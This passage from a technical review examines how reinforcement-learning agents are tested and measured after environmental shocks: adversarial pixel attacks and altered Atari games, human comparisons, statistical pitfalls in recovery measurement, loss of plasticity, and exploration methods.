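After deployment, a developer usually can't choose when a shock happens or repeat the same days without it. For this case, Fujimoto and colleagues record the agent's returns while shifts occur at random and then forecast the next 100 episodes. They use Holt's damped trend method, which keeps a running estimate of the current level ℓ and the current slope b:

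ℓ_t = α y_t + (1 − α)(ℓ_t−1 + φ b_t−1)

b_t = β (ℓ_t − ℓ_t−1) + (1 − β) φ b_t−1

Forecast for h episodes ahead = ℓ_t + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) b_t

Here y_t is the latest return. The settings α and β, both between 0 and 1, determine how strongly new data change the level and the slope. The damping factor φ, also between 0 and 1, makes the predicted trend fade out. If the level is 80, the slope is −2 per episode and φ is 0.9, the forecast falls by 1.8 in the next episode and by less in each later one, levelling off at 62. Without damping, it would keep falling by 2 per episode.

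Each forecast has a 99% prediction interval, a range intended to contain 99% of future returns. The level is 99% because 95% intervals from this method tend to be too narrow. One algorithm counts as significantly better than another if its forecast is higher and their intervals don't overlap.

This rule is strict because a prediction interval covers the scatter of individual returns, so two noisy agents can have overlapping intervals even when there is plenty of evidence that one has a higher average. It is also lenient, because the forecast assumes that the future will resemble the recorded period. If the random shifts in that period were all mild, the interval doesn't account for a severe one. The forecast also has no control run, so it can't separate the effect of the shifts from other causes of decline.

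### Attacked game players and replaced teammates

Fujimoto and colleagues tried both methods on nine Atari games. They used publicly available agents already trained with PPO or advantage actor-critic (A2C), another common learning algorithm, and kept the agents' weights fixed. The shock was an attack on the images the agents saw, using the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, this method works out whether brightening or darkening it would disturb the network's choice more, then changes it by a fixed amount ε in that direction.

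Each agent played 100 games per title, and the attacks began at the 50th. The plots treat each life as an episode because the score builds up across the lives in a game and resets to zero when a new game starts, which would look like a sudden drop. Qbert gives the player four lives, so its plots cover 400 episodes, with the shock at episode 200. Performance generally fell as ε increased and was clearly below the control runs at ε = 0.5 and above. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ε of 0.5 is a very large change to an image.

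After the attacks began, PPO's cumulative return generally fell at least as much as A2C's, and much more in Qbert and Space Invaders under the strongest attacks. In Asteroids and Road Runner, A2C's return stayed level or rose slightly. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that these A2C agents were more robust to constant attacks.

When the attacks came at random, PPO had the higher forecast instead, although the intervals overlapped in every game except Pong, where PPO was significantly better. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that PPO recovers and chooses better actions whenever the images are clean. The methods also differ in that difference-in-differences compares each agent with its own earlier performance, while the forecast compares the agents' scores directly. Published scores for these agents are higher for PPO than for A2C in every Atari game without attacks, so PPO had more points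 to lose. For example, an agent that falls from 400 to 100 has a worse cumulative impact than one that falls from 100 to 50, but it still scores twice as much.

In Breakout, stronger attacks made PPO's prediction interval narrower, because the agent no longer reached its highest scores. This weakens the recommendation to prefer agents with small intervals, because an agent that always scored zero would have the smallest interval.

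The other demonstration used PowerGridworld, a simulation of electrical power systems. Five PPO agents help run a set of buildings and must coordinate to keep a shared voltage within legal limits, or all five receive a penalty. Halfway through the test, Fujimoto and colleagues replaced one, two or three of the agents with outsiders from another group of five. That group had achieved a similar score, so the outsiders were competent but had trained with different partners.

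Replacing one or two agents with trained outsiders made little difference, but replacing three caused a dramatic fall in performance. A single untrained replacement did much more harm than three trained outsiders. A team may therefore cope with a few competent strangers but still fail because of one incompetent member, especially if all members share a penalty. The experiment used only one group size, so it isn't clear whether three outsiders caused the fall because they were a majority or because there were three of them. Each group also came from a single training run, so another pair of groups might have had more or less compatible habits.

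The same caution applies to the Atari results, because the ten random seeds in each experiment varied the test and not the training. The results are therefore better evidence about those particular trained agents than about PPO and A2C in general. Both demonstrations also used fixed agents and applied the shock between episodes, which makes them close to static perturbation tests. They measured damage well, but there was little recovery to measure.

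### Control runs in a random world

Fujimoto and colleagues say a weakness of their method is that it assumes a deterministic environment. Even with a deterministic environment and identical seeds, calculations on a graphics processor can differ slightly between runs, so the researchers followed the software developers' advice for preventing this. A tester can check for such differences by doing the control run twice, since the two curves should be identical.

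When an environment contains chance events, such as the lock that jams one time in ten, reusing the seed doesn't guarantee that those events turn out the same way in both runs. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain why in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, using epidemic simulations. A program normally takes its random numbers in order from one long list. Suppose a simulated vaccine has no effect, but the program still draws a number for each person to check whether it protected them. Those extra draws use up part of the list, so every later event receives a different number and the epidemic takes a different course.

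The same thing can happen in a shock test. After the keys switch, the agent tries the door two more times than in the control run, so the program draws two extra random numbers to decide whether the lock jams. From then on, events in the two runs get different random numbers, even in parts of the grid that have nothing to do with the door. Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "lock, episode 12, third attempt". The same event then gets the same number in both runs, whatever happened before it.

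This problem is less serious for averages than for individual runs. Buffalo and colleagues point out that many independent runs still give the correct average for each condition. What matching does is reduce the noise. For M pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated effect is

Var = (1/M) × [ Var(S) + Var(C) − 2 Cov(S, C) ]

The covariance, Cov(S, C), is positive if lucky runs with the shock tend to be paired with lucky control runs. Suppose both sets of returns have a standard deviation of 20. If the runs are unrelated, the bracket is 400 + 400 = 800. If the matched runs have a correlation of 0.9, it is 800 − 720 = 80, so a tenth as many pairs give the same precision. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) uses the same principle to measure how much each agent contributes to fighting a simulated fire. Shared and independent random numbers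 give the same expected contribution but different variances.

For a shock within an episode, the tester can save the complete simulation state just before the change and start both runs from there. The simulator in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) does this, so the two runs have the same past and differ only in the change the tester makes. For a learning agent, the saved state must include its weights and stored experience as well as the positions of objects.

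Buffalo and colleagues' vaccine example also suggests a check. The tester can run the code that introduces the shock but have it replace the yellow lock with an identical yellow lock. If the returns differ from those of the control run, something other than the new rules is affecting them.

### Too few runs

Even good control runs can't make up for a small sample. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists many reasons why results vary between runs, including the network's random starting weights, the agent's exploration and the order in which it revisits stored experience, and calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". With n seeds and a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the average is s/√n. Over 30 episodes, A and B differ by only 2.5 per episode. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 20, each agent's average over five seeds has a standard error of about 9, which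 is far too large to tell them apart. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half the difference would take about 500 seeds per agent.

In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable the usual error bars are. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic environments, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. Then they repeatedly drew small samples from these runs and calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The intervals became reliable only with 10, 50 or 100 seeds per combination, depending on how they weighted the environments and the algorithms used to scale the scores. With 10 seeds, the intervals were reliable mainly because they were so wide that they couldn't distinguish the algorithms. Highly cited papers in the field often use one, three or five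 seeds.

Fujimoto and colleagues recommend ten seeds and take the number from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). That paper found that ten runs per task gave good confidence intervals when runs from many tasks were pooled into one score, and that intervals from three runs were too narrow. It also warned that bootstrapping is less useful for a single task with few runs. A plot of one shock in one game covers a single task, so the recommendation of ten seeds doesn't really apply to it.

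Pairing can help here too. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains every version of an algorithm on the same 50 seeds, subtracts the results seed by seed, and calculates the uncertainty of the average difference. A shock test can do the same with each shocked run and its control run. But pairing only removes random variation that the two runs share, and they may have little in common after a long recovery.

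### What averages hide

Fujimoto and colleagues use three imaginary agents in a gradually worsening world to show how average return can hide important differences. All three have an average return of 10, but the first agent's return stays level, the second's declines slowly, and the third's starts highest and ends lowest. Few people would choose the third agent for a long deployment.

Smoothing can hide a shock in a similar way. Some plots in the same study show a rolling average over 25 episodes. If an agent's score falls from 100 to zero for five episodes and then recovers fully, that average never goes below 80. Averaging runs with random change points has the same effect, because the sharp drops occur at different times and blend into a gentle slope. Lining up the runs by change point before averaging prevents this blending.

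*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) lines up its results in this way and finds that groups of environments with similar initial drops can differ in how much of the loss remains several tasks later. In sequences with two changes, average scores over the first four affected tasks rose from 55.9 after the first change to 62.2 after the second. This rise does not necessarily mean that the agents got better at recovering, because the tasks and the changes were different each time and the later ones may have been easier.

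Averaging over seeds can also produce a curve that resembles none of the runs. If half of the runs recover to 100 and the other half stay at zero, the average levels off at 50, which looks like a partial recovery. Plotting the individual runs is enough to reveal the split.

### Leaving out the runs that failed

Recovery time is defined only for runs that recover, so its average can be misleading unless the share of runs that recovered is also reported. In one experiment in *Is Exploration All You Need?*, harmless lava suddenly became deadly. Among runs that adapted, the fastest agent used an exploration method called RE3 and took 896,000 steps on average, compared with 963,000 for NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights. But only 20% of the RE3 runs adapted, compared with 80% for NoisyNets. The study used ten seeds, so the RE3 average came from at most two runs.

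Counting each failed run as, say, 5 million steps would change the averages to about 4.2 million for RE3 and 1.8 million for NoisyNets. Tr-AUC also reverses the order, because it includes the runs that failed to adapt. NoisyNets scores 0.84, the best of all the methods, while RE3 scores 0.68, below the 0.74 of a PPO agent with no added exploration method. The study states which runs each table includes and gives the proportion that adapted in a separate table.

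Both scores still exclude runs that never learned the original task, so an algorithm that learns unreliably is judged only on its better runs. In the switched-keys test, one method's recovery rate was 0.857, or six out of seven, which implies that three of its ten runs had been excluded.

Medical researchers use Kaplan–Meier curves when a study ends before every patient has recovered, and the same method works for runs that end before the agent recovers. At each moment, it calculates the proportion of still-unrecovered runs that recover then. A run that ends without recovering counts as unrecovered until it ends and is left out of the calculation after that. If only two of ten runs have recovered when the experiment ends, the curve shows 80% unrecovered, and the median recovery time is longer than the experiment.

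*Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) applies this to robots. A tester nudges the gripper or the object, or briefly disturbs the contact between them, and times how long the robot takes to return to nearly the same movements as in an undisturbed attempt. The study includes Kaplan–Meier curves, but it also reports a median based only on the attempts with a recorded recovery, which brings back the original bias. It also makes the questionable choice to remove any attempt that fails within half a second of the disturbance from the calculation, as though its recovery time were merely unknown. Kaplan–Meier curves are accurate only if such attempts would have recovered at the same rate as the others, but a robot that has failed the task won't recover. It would be more accurate to count these attempts as permanent failures and report their proportion next to the recovery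 times.

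## Do agents that no longer learn survive small changes to a familiar task?

A fixed agent with no record of recent events can't recover the performance it loses after a shock. Blüml and colleagues measured this loss in Atari video games, where trained agents often beat skilled human players. They changed small details of games the agents had mastered, mostly in ways that should make the game easier or leave it about as hard. The agents usually scored far lower after the change, while people usually scored higher.

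Atari agents can overfit, which means they learn details of the training game that don't carry over to other versions. In 2018, for example, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling found that agents trained with deep Q-learning did badly on harder versions of the games they had trained on. Blüml and colleagues later tested agents on easier versions, and had people play them too.

### Changing one rule through the game's memory

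The source code of Atari games isn't public, so testers can't simply rewrite a rule, but they can change the game's memory while it runs. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and researchers have worked out what many of them hold. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that uses this knowledge to make variants of the games. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. The tool offered 50 variants in 2024 and more than 220 a year later.

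Changing how a game plays can take more work. One variant of Pong makes the computer opponent, which normally follows the ball up and down, stand still after it returns a shot:

1. At every step, the tool checks whether the ball is travelling towards the agent.
2. If it is, the tool overwrites the opponent's height with the previous value, so the paddle stays where it hit the ball.
3. Once the agent returns the ball, the tool stops overwriting and the opponent moves normally again.

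The tester also has to find the right byte. Pong stores the opponent's height in both byte 21 and byte 50, but only a change to byte 21 moves the paddle. The game replaces any new value in byte 50 at the next step.

The ball flies as before, so a player who watches it should do at least as well as in the original game. But an agent that uses the height of the opponent's paddle as a spurious cue to the ball's current position will be misled, because the paddle now marks where the ball began its flight. The first side to reach 21 points wins, and an agent acting at random loses by about 20.6. PPO won the original game by 18 points on average and lost the variant by 15.

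The lower score alone doesn't prove this explanation, because the variant might be harder for PPO for some other reason. Delfosse and colleagues had already trained new PPO agents on the variant, and these won by 18.1 points. Agents trained on the ordinary game won it by 16.0 points but lost the variant by 12.6. PPO can therefore learn to play the variant well, so the lower score comes from what the agents had learned on the ordinary game.

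How often a cue must match the right answer before an agent relies on it probably varies by task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) gives one estimate from a very different setting, in which agents learn when to call software tools. These agents learned to choose a tool based on superficial wording in the prompt, but this habit largely disappeared when the wording matched the task less than about 80% of the time. Pong's opponent follows the ball by design, so it tracks the ball much more reliably than that.

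### Seventeen games for the agents, fifteen for people

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of deep-learning agent: PPO, deep Q-learning (DQN), three later versions of DQN, and IMPALA, a method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. They used 17 games for which trained agents were available, with one to four variants of each. They report 30 variants but list 32. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, about 39 days of continuous play at normal speed. They played 30 episodes of each version with their weights fixed.

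Scores in different games aren't comparable, so the study uses a relative measure:

Performance change = [(S_variant − R_variant) − (S_original − R_original)] / |S_original − R_original|

S is the agent's score in each version, and R is the score of an agent acting at random. A value of 0 means no change, and −100% means the agent does no better than random play in the variant.

For the human comparison, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online and gave each person one of 15 games. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played one variant for 15 minutes. They received £7 plus a bonus of up to £3 based on their scores in both versions. The researchers analysed data from 128 of the 160 people who finished, excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. Elsewhere, the paper gives this number as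 134, with at least eight people per game.

### What happened to the scores

Human scores rose on the variants in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars replaced two of the banks, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze changed. All six kinds of agent did worse overall on the variants. IMPALA held up best, and its average across the larger set of variants stayed above the level of expert human players. But it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

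| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Boxing | Player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
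| River Raid | Player can shoot only when necessary | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| StarGunner | No mountains | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

Unlike the fast gradient sign attacks on Atari images described earlier, these changes were not designed to fool a particular network, but their damage is still hard to predict from how large they look. In Breakout, PPO scored 413 when all the blocks turned red, slightly more than in the original game, but only 4 when the paddle and ball turned red instead. In Space Invaders, moving the protective shields one pixel to the right made no clear difference to PPO, but DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314.

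In Freeway, which agent copes better with stopped cars depends on the variant, so testing on only one could be misleading. With all the cars stopped, IMPALA did much better than PPO. Another variant also stops the cars but, judging by its name, leaves them at the edge of the screen. In that variant, PPO scored 39, more than in the original game, and IMPALA scored only 11.

Judging by the published scores, the count of 10 games for IMPALA must include Bowling, even though IMPALA's score there rose from 45 to 62. The formula counts this as a loss because the random agent scored 90 on the variant, which leaves only two pins standing. The other nine games are clear failures.

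### Why an easier game is the sharper test

Blüml and colleagues prefer to test agents with changes that make a game easier. A player who responds to the right things should score at least as well in an easier game, so a large drop points to a fault in the policy. A drop in a harder game is harder to interpret. If an agent starts to lose at Pong when the ball's speed is doubled, it may have relied on a spurious cue, or the ball may be too fast for anyone to return.

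This works only if the change makes the task easier for a player with the right policy. Blüml and colleagues call a variant a simplification if people score at least as well on it as on the original. That is a sensible check, but people may score well by doing something the agent never had a reason to learn.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs through a level to reach her joey and can also earn points by punching monkeys. In the variant without monkeys or coconuts, the level is safe, and people went straight for the joey, while all six kinds of agent scored close to zero. But new PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on this variant also scored zero, as did new agents in a version of Donkey Kong without barrels. People scored 12,200 in this Kangaroo variant, so points were available, but PPO didn't find them within 10 million frames of training.

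An agent that scored zero in Kangaroo had lost its usual source of points and had never learned the other one, so the zero doesn't show that it misread the screen. The same may well apply to Seaquest, whose variant removes the sharks and submarines that agents shoot for points. These results still matter to a developer who wanted an agent that rescues the joey, because a high score had hidden that it didn't. But the agent had done what the scoring rewarded, so the fault lies at least partly in the reward.

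Ms. Pac-Man is closer to Pong. Delfosse and colleagues' PPO agents scored 2,312 in the familiar maze and 456 in the new one, while agents trained in the new maze scored 2,228 there. The new maze was about as easy to learn as the old one, so most of the drop came from the policy having learned a particular layout. Human scores also fell in the 2025 version of this test. Blüml and colleagues think tiredness is the more likely cause, but people may also have learned routes that didn't carry over.

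To find out whether the algorithm could have done better on the variant, training new agents on it is more informative than asking people to play it. It also takes more compute, since every variant needs its own training run.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

Blüml and colleagues conclude from the human results that the agents are far from human intelligence, which they define in a footnote as the ability to adapt to this kind of simplification. But the people and the agents faced different tests.

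The human participants could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variant. A game of Freeway lasts two minutes and 16 seconds, so each person could play about six games, and the analysis averages the middle half of each person's scores. A participant who failed in the first game and then worked out what had changed could still get a good result. The agents could not adapt because their weights were fixed and they saw only the last four frames, so the test measured their robustness.

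Players tell the two boxers apart by colour, so in the Boxing variant, a player whose boxer turns red may not know which one to control. A person can find out by pressing a key and seeing which boxer moves, but a fixed agent that sees only four frames has no such way to find out and remember.

People also already knew things that the agents didn't, such as that a stationary car is safer than a moving one and that a paddle still works after it changes colour. Some may have been warned of the change too, which would not happen in a shock test. The sample instruction screen for Freeway includes the line "All cars are stopped", although the study also asked participants afterwards to identify the change.

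The study also can't separate the effect of the variant from the effect of practice, because everyone played the original first and had practised for at least 25 minutes before reaching the variant. In Breakout, where the average rose from 8 to 10, practice seems a better explanation than the red paddle. The study needed a control group that played the original again for the last 15 minutes.

In 7 of the 13 games where human scores rose, the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlap. The same people played both versions, so comparing each person's two scores might have been more precise, but only eight or nine people played each game.

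The relative measure can also exaggerate small differences. In Boxing, the human average rose from −2.75 to −0.93, which counts as a 53% improvement even though participants did slightly worse than the random agent in both versions. In Pong, PPO's score collapsed to a 15-point loss, about as bad as the human result in the original game. These participants were beginners with less than an hour of practice, while the agents had the equivalent of 39 days. Someone who had played one version of Pong for that long might also have habits that were hard to break.

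The main difference remains despite this. In raw scores, PPO beat the participants in 12 of the 15 original games but in only 2 of the 15 variants. The human advantage in River Raid and Kangaroo is also probably too large for practice to explain. The results are good evidence that these fixed agents weren't robust, but they don't show how agents would compare with people if both could learn from the changed game. A fairer test could use only each person's first game on the variant, or let the agents keep learning too. Letting them learn might not help much, though, because fifteen minutes of play gives an Atari agent only about 13,500 decisions.

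The variants are also static perturbation tests, not shocks, but the difference is probably small for agents that see only four frames at a time. The tool that freezes Pong's opponent rewrites the game's memory at every step, so a tester could create a real shock by starting the rewriting halfway through a game.

### Agents that see objects

An agent that learns from raw pixels has to work out which parts of the screen matter. Object-centred agents get this information directly, either as a simplified image that marks where each object is or as a list of objects and their positions. Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds, all trained with PPO.

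These agents mostly withstood changes of colour. One that saw objects as plain shapes scored 259 in Breakout and 256 after the paddle and ball turned red. This is almost guaranteed, because the agent's input doesn't include colour. Some changes to the gameplay also did little damage. In the Pong variant, two kinds of agent with simplified images still won by 12 points. But most object-centred agents lost heavily when the gameplay changed, and all of them scored zero in the Kangaroo and Seaquest variants. SCoBots, whose policies are decision trees, were the most robust, losing less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

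One reason may be the way these agents describe positions. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the positions are usually measured from a fixed corner of the screen. A prize five pixels to the player's right then gives different numbers at every place on the screen, and the agent has to learn the same response again for each one. They replaced each position with one relative to the player:

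Relative position = position of the object − position of the player

The same subtraction applies to velocities. If everything on the screen moves ten pixels to the left, both positions change by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change.

Derstroff and colleagues trained agents on the original games and tested them on ten HackAtari variants. With ordinary positions, a simple network lost 62% of its performance and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, lost 30%. With positions given relative to a reference object, the losses fell to 7% and 4%. Someone has to choose a suitable reference object for each game, and the experiments assumed that the agent always knows exactly where every object is, which a robot with a camera wouldn't.

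### How much depends on the choice of variants

In the same experiment, PPO agents that learned from pixels lost only 7%, which seems to conflict with the collapses in the 2025 study. The results differ partly because most of the variants were different. In Pong, for example, Derstroff and colleagues' variant removes the opponent from the list of objects but leaves the picture unchanged, so the pixel agents were playing ordinary Pong. The average also leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so an agent could fail completely in two of the ten games with little effect on it.

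Another test in the same paper gave the opposite impression. Derstroff and colleagues trimmed part of the empty border, which shifted the picture slightly without cutting off any of the game, and the pixel agents lost 88%. How robust pixel agents look therefore depends heavily on what the tester changes.

Blüml and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They list the lack of a common difficulty scale as a limitation, which makes it hard to judge how serious a given drop is. They also warn that Atari games look nothing like most real environments, so the results may not carry over to more realistic tasks.

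In a follow-up, *JAXtari*, the same group (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic result with more varied changes. They rewrote Atari games from scratch so that testers can edit the rules directly and, for example, move the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions aren't in the original game's memory. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games, with three seeds for each, and found that scores fell under most of the changes, including simplifications. They caution that some changes alter the goal, the difficulty or the best policy, and recommend reporting changes to images, dynamics and rewards separately, so that the zero scores in Kangaroo would not be averaged with the scores from Breakout with a red paddle.

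Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may also become overfitted to the variants as more people use them. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) already tests agents on all 25 variants of Breakout, and *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) uses simplified versions of Kangaroo and Seaquest. Both train their agents on the original games. But if researchers keep choosing the designs that do best on the same published variants, the designs can become fitted to those variants even though no agent trains on them. Testers could reduce this risk by writing new variants and keeping them private, much as some benchmarks hold back levels for testing.

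## How quickly do agents that keep learning recover?

An agent that keeps learning can regain performance that a fixed agent loses permanently, but it may need a large part of its original training time to do so. In Balloch's later version of the key-switching test, plain PPO learned the original task in about 2.6 million steps on average. After the switch, it needed another 1.5 million to recover, although only the working key had changed.

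Earlier training can even be worse than none. In another of Balloch's grids, a short route to the goal runs through lava. While the lava was harmless, PPO learned the task in about 70,000 steps. Then the lava became deadly, and touching it ended the episode with no reward. Four runs in ten never recovered, and the others took 2.6 million steps on average. Agents that faced deadly lava from the start learned the same maze in an average of 1.7 million steps. These averages leave out failed runs and vary widely, so the difference is only suggestive. But it fits the explanation in *Is Exploration All You Need?* that a network trained to run straight at the goal overfits so badly that its weights hinder learning the harder maze.

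### Why a trained agent relearns slowly

Training makes successful actions more likely, so the agent tries the alternatives less and less. If a trained policy picks up the blue key in one episode out of 1,000 and then uses it on the door one time in ten, it will open the door about once in 10,000 episodes. Failed attempts with the yellow key gradually speed up the search, but the agent starts out exploring very little.

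Many agents also learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they train on repeatedly. If the buffer holds 500,000 steps from before the change, then 10,000 steps after the change only about 2% of its data comes from the new environment. An agent that samples uniformly will then draw about 98% of its training examples from experience collected under rules that may no longer hold. PPO avoids this problem because it discards its data after each round of updates.

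Retraining also risks catastrophic forgetting, because the same weights serve many purposes. Balloch gives the example of a drone that learned to follow cars along roads and now has to follow other drones. Retraining will probably erode what it knows about roads, and it will have to relearn this if a later job requires it. A sudden change makes the problem worse because the agent's predictions of future reward are then far off, and large errors cause large updates to the weights.

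### Loss of plasticity

Besides forgetting old skills, a network can become worse at learning new ones, which is called loss of plasticity. A common test is Slippery Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk while the ground's friction changes every 2 million steps. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that ordinary PPO eventually collapses in this test. They prevented the collapse with L2 regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero, and got better results by adding continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small share of the least useful weights to random values.

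The latest evidence suggests that much of this collapse comes from how the agent explores. PPO usually controls a robot by choosing an average action and adding random noise with standard deviation σ. PPO can adjust σ during training, and it tends to shrink as the agent becomes more successful. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under mild assumptions a small σ also makes learning unstable:

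Size of the gradient ≳ constant / σ

Sharpness of the loss ≳ constant / σ²

The gradient determines the direction and size of each update. Sharpness measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Standard gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the sharpness can grow a hundredfold, which would shrink the largest stable learning rate by the same factor. An agent that keeps its old learning rate may then overshoot at every update. Measurements on a simulated robot arm agreed with both formulas.

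Grieco and colleagues then repeated the Slippery Ant test with 100 seeds and recorded σ. In ordinary PPO, σ collapsed along with the reward, while L2 regularisation kept it larger. In one follow-up experiment, they let σ shrink as usual but lowered the learning rate in proportion to σ². The agent no longer collapsed, but its reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. In another, they gave ordinary PPO the same values of σ over time as the L2-regularised agents, and it performed about as well as those agents. Lowering the learning rate therefore prevented the collapse, but restoring the ability to adapt required a larger σ.

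They also dispute part of the *Nature* result. When they removed the noise and tested only the average actions, agents with continual backpropagation scored about 20% lower than agents with L2 regularisation alone. Their conclusion that σ fully explains why these remedies work seems too strong. Copying σ reproduced the benefit in one environment, but L2 regularisation may have other effects elsewhere. The argument also covers only policies with this kind of noise, so it doesn't directly apply to grid worlds, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions.

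Other algorithms may lose plasticity for different reasons. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes the loss partly to gradients that shrink during training. Its remedy, which restores gradient size in agents with a replay buffer, improved learning on simulated humanoid robots. Grieco and colleagues, by contrast, found that gradients grow as σ falls, so a tester who sees slow recovery can't infer the cause from the return alone.

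### Eleven ways to explore, five changes

If trained agents explore too little, a better exploration method should speed up recovery. Balloch tested plain PPO and ten versions that each added a different exploration method on five changes. Four changes took place in small grids, and the fifth doubled the length of a simulated walking robot's thighs. The table gives the average number of steps to recovery, in millions, for seven of the eleven agents. None of the four omitted agents was the outright fastest on any change. The percentages are the share of runs that recovered after the change that made lava deadly.

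| Agent | What it adds to PPO | Different key | Deadly lava | Harmless lava | Walls become lava | Longer thighs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Nothing | 1.50 | 2.56 (60%) | 0.02 | 0.65 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets | Random noise in the network's weights | 0.97 | 0.96 (80%) | 0.08 | 0.59 | 1.69 |
| DIAYN | A reward for developing behaviours that are easy to tell apart | 1.52 | 3.65 (30%) | 0.06 | 0.54 | 1.66 |
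| RE3 | A reward for visiting a wide spread of states | 1.21 | 0.90 (20%) | 0.02 | 0.41 | 4.32 |
| RND | A reward for states that still look unfamiliar to a second network | 1.23 | 4.64 (30%) | 0.02 | 0.53 | 2.81 |
| NGU | A reward for states that are new in this episode and rare in training | 1.58 | 2.39 (40%) | 0.06 | 0.44 | 3.71 |
| ICM | A reward for outcomes of its actions that it predicts badly | 1.57 | 7.58 (30%) | 0.02 | 0.77 | 4.18 |

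NoisyNets has the best overall record. It recovered about a third faster than plain PPO after the key switch and twice as fast after the change to the robot's legs. The averages in the deadly-lava column are much less reliable because they exclude the many runs that never recovered. The key column also excludes failures, including one of the nine NoisyNets runs that had learned the original task. When walls became lava, results varied so much between runs that the ranking of the methods means little.

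Balloch concludes that the most useful methods add randomness or reward variety, and that these methods learn the original task more slowly but adapt faster. The key-switch results hardly support this trade-off, since RE3 was among the fastest to learn the original task and the second fastest to recover. Balloch attributes ICM's poor results to the fact that it rewards only changes that the agent causes, so it may ignore a change in the environment itself. This explanation is less convincing for the key switch, because the agent discovers that change through its own action and ICM was hardly slower than plain PPO.

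Recovery speed also depends on the kind of task. A robot with longer legs needs slightly different movements, and small random variations are likely to include some of them. An agent with the wrong key needs a different sequence of actions, and most of those actions earn no reward until the door opens. This may be why DIAYN was among the fastest to recover on the robot task but no better than plain PPO on the key switch.

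### A better route that nobody looks for

When lava becomes harmless, the old route still earns its usual reward, so nothing makes the old behaviour less likely. The agent has also learned to avoid the only squares where it could discover the change. In a similar maze on an 8-by-8 grid, Balloch's agents earned 0.972 by going around the lava and 0.991 by crossing it. The reward there is

1 − (steps taken / 640)

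so the new route cuts the journey from about 18 steps to 6, but raises the reward by only 2%. An agent that crosses the lava by chance gets little extra reward for it.

This also helps explain the suspiciously fast recoveries in the harmless-lava column. If the rewards were similar in that maze, the old route already earned 98% of the best possible reward, above the 95% threshold for recovery.

NoisyNets, the best method after the key switch, did worst here on the score that combines performance before and after the change. DIAYN did best, probably because its extra reward encourages it to keep trying distinct routes. Balloch kept every method's exploration bonus at full strength throughout. Developers often let the bonus fade during training, and if it had faded here, most of these agents might never have found the new route.

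### Learning a model of the world

PPO is model-free, meaning it learns which actions to take without learning to predict their results. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts those results, and can practise inside it. This should help after a shock, because once the model predicts that the blue key opens the door, the agent can rehearse the new route many times without taking a step in the environment.

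Balloch compared PPO with two model-based agents. DreamerV2, from a widely used family of agents called Dreamer, has a neural network as its world model and trains its policy entirely on imagined experience. WorldCloner, which Balloch and colleagues designed, combines a PPO policy with a world model made of explicit rules. Each rule has three parts: the conditions in which it applies, an action, and the effect of that action. After the keys switch, WorldCloner adapts as follows:

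1. The agent uses the yellow key on the door, and the door stays shut. This contradicts the rule that the yellow key opens it.
2. After repeated failures, WorldCloner turns learning back on and deletes the rule.
3. In imagination, standing at the door with the yellow key no longer leads to the goal. The policy comes to value that position less and explores more.
4. The agent eventually tries the blue key. One success is enough to create a new rule, and the agent can then practise the new route in imagination.

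WorldCloner trained on 60% real and 40% imagined experience. With more imagination than that, it didn't recover fully.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different key | 2.25 million steps | 0.53 million | 0.98 million |
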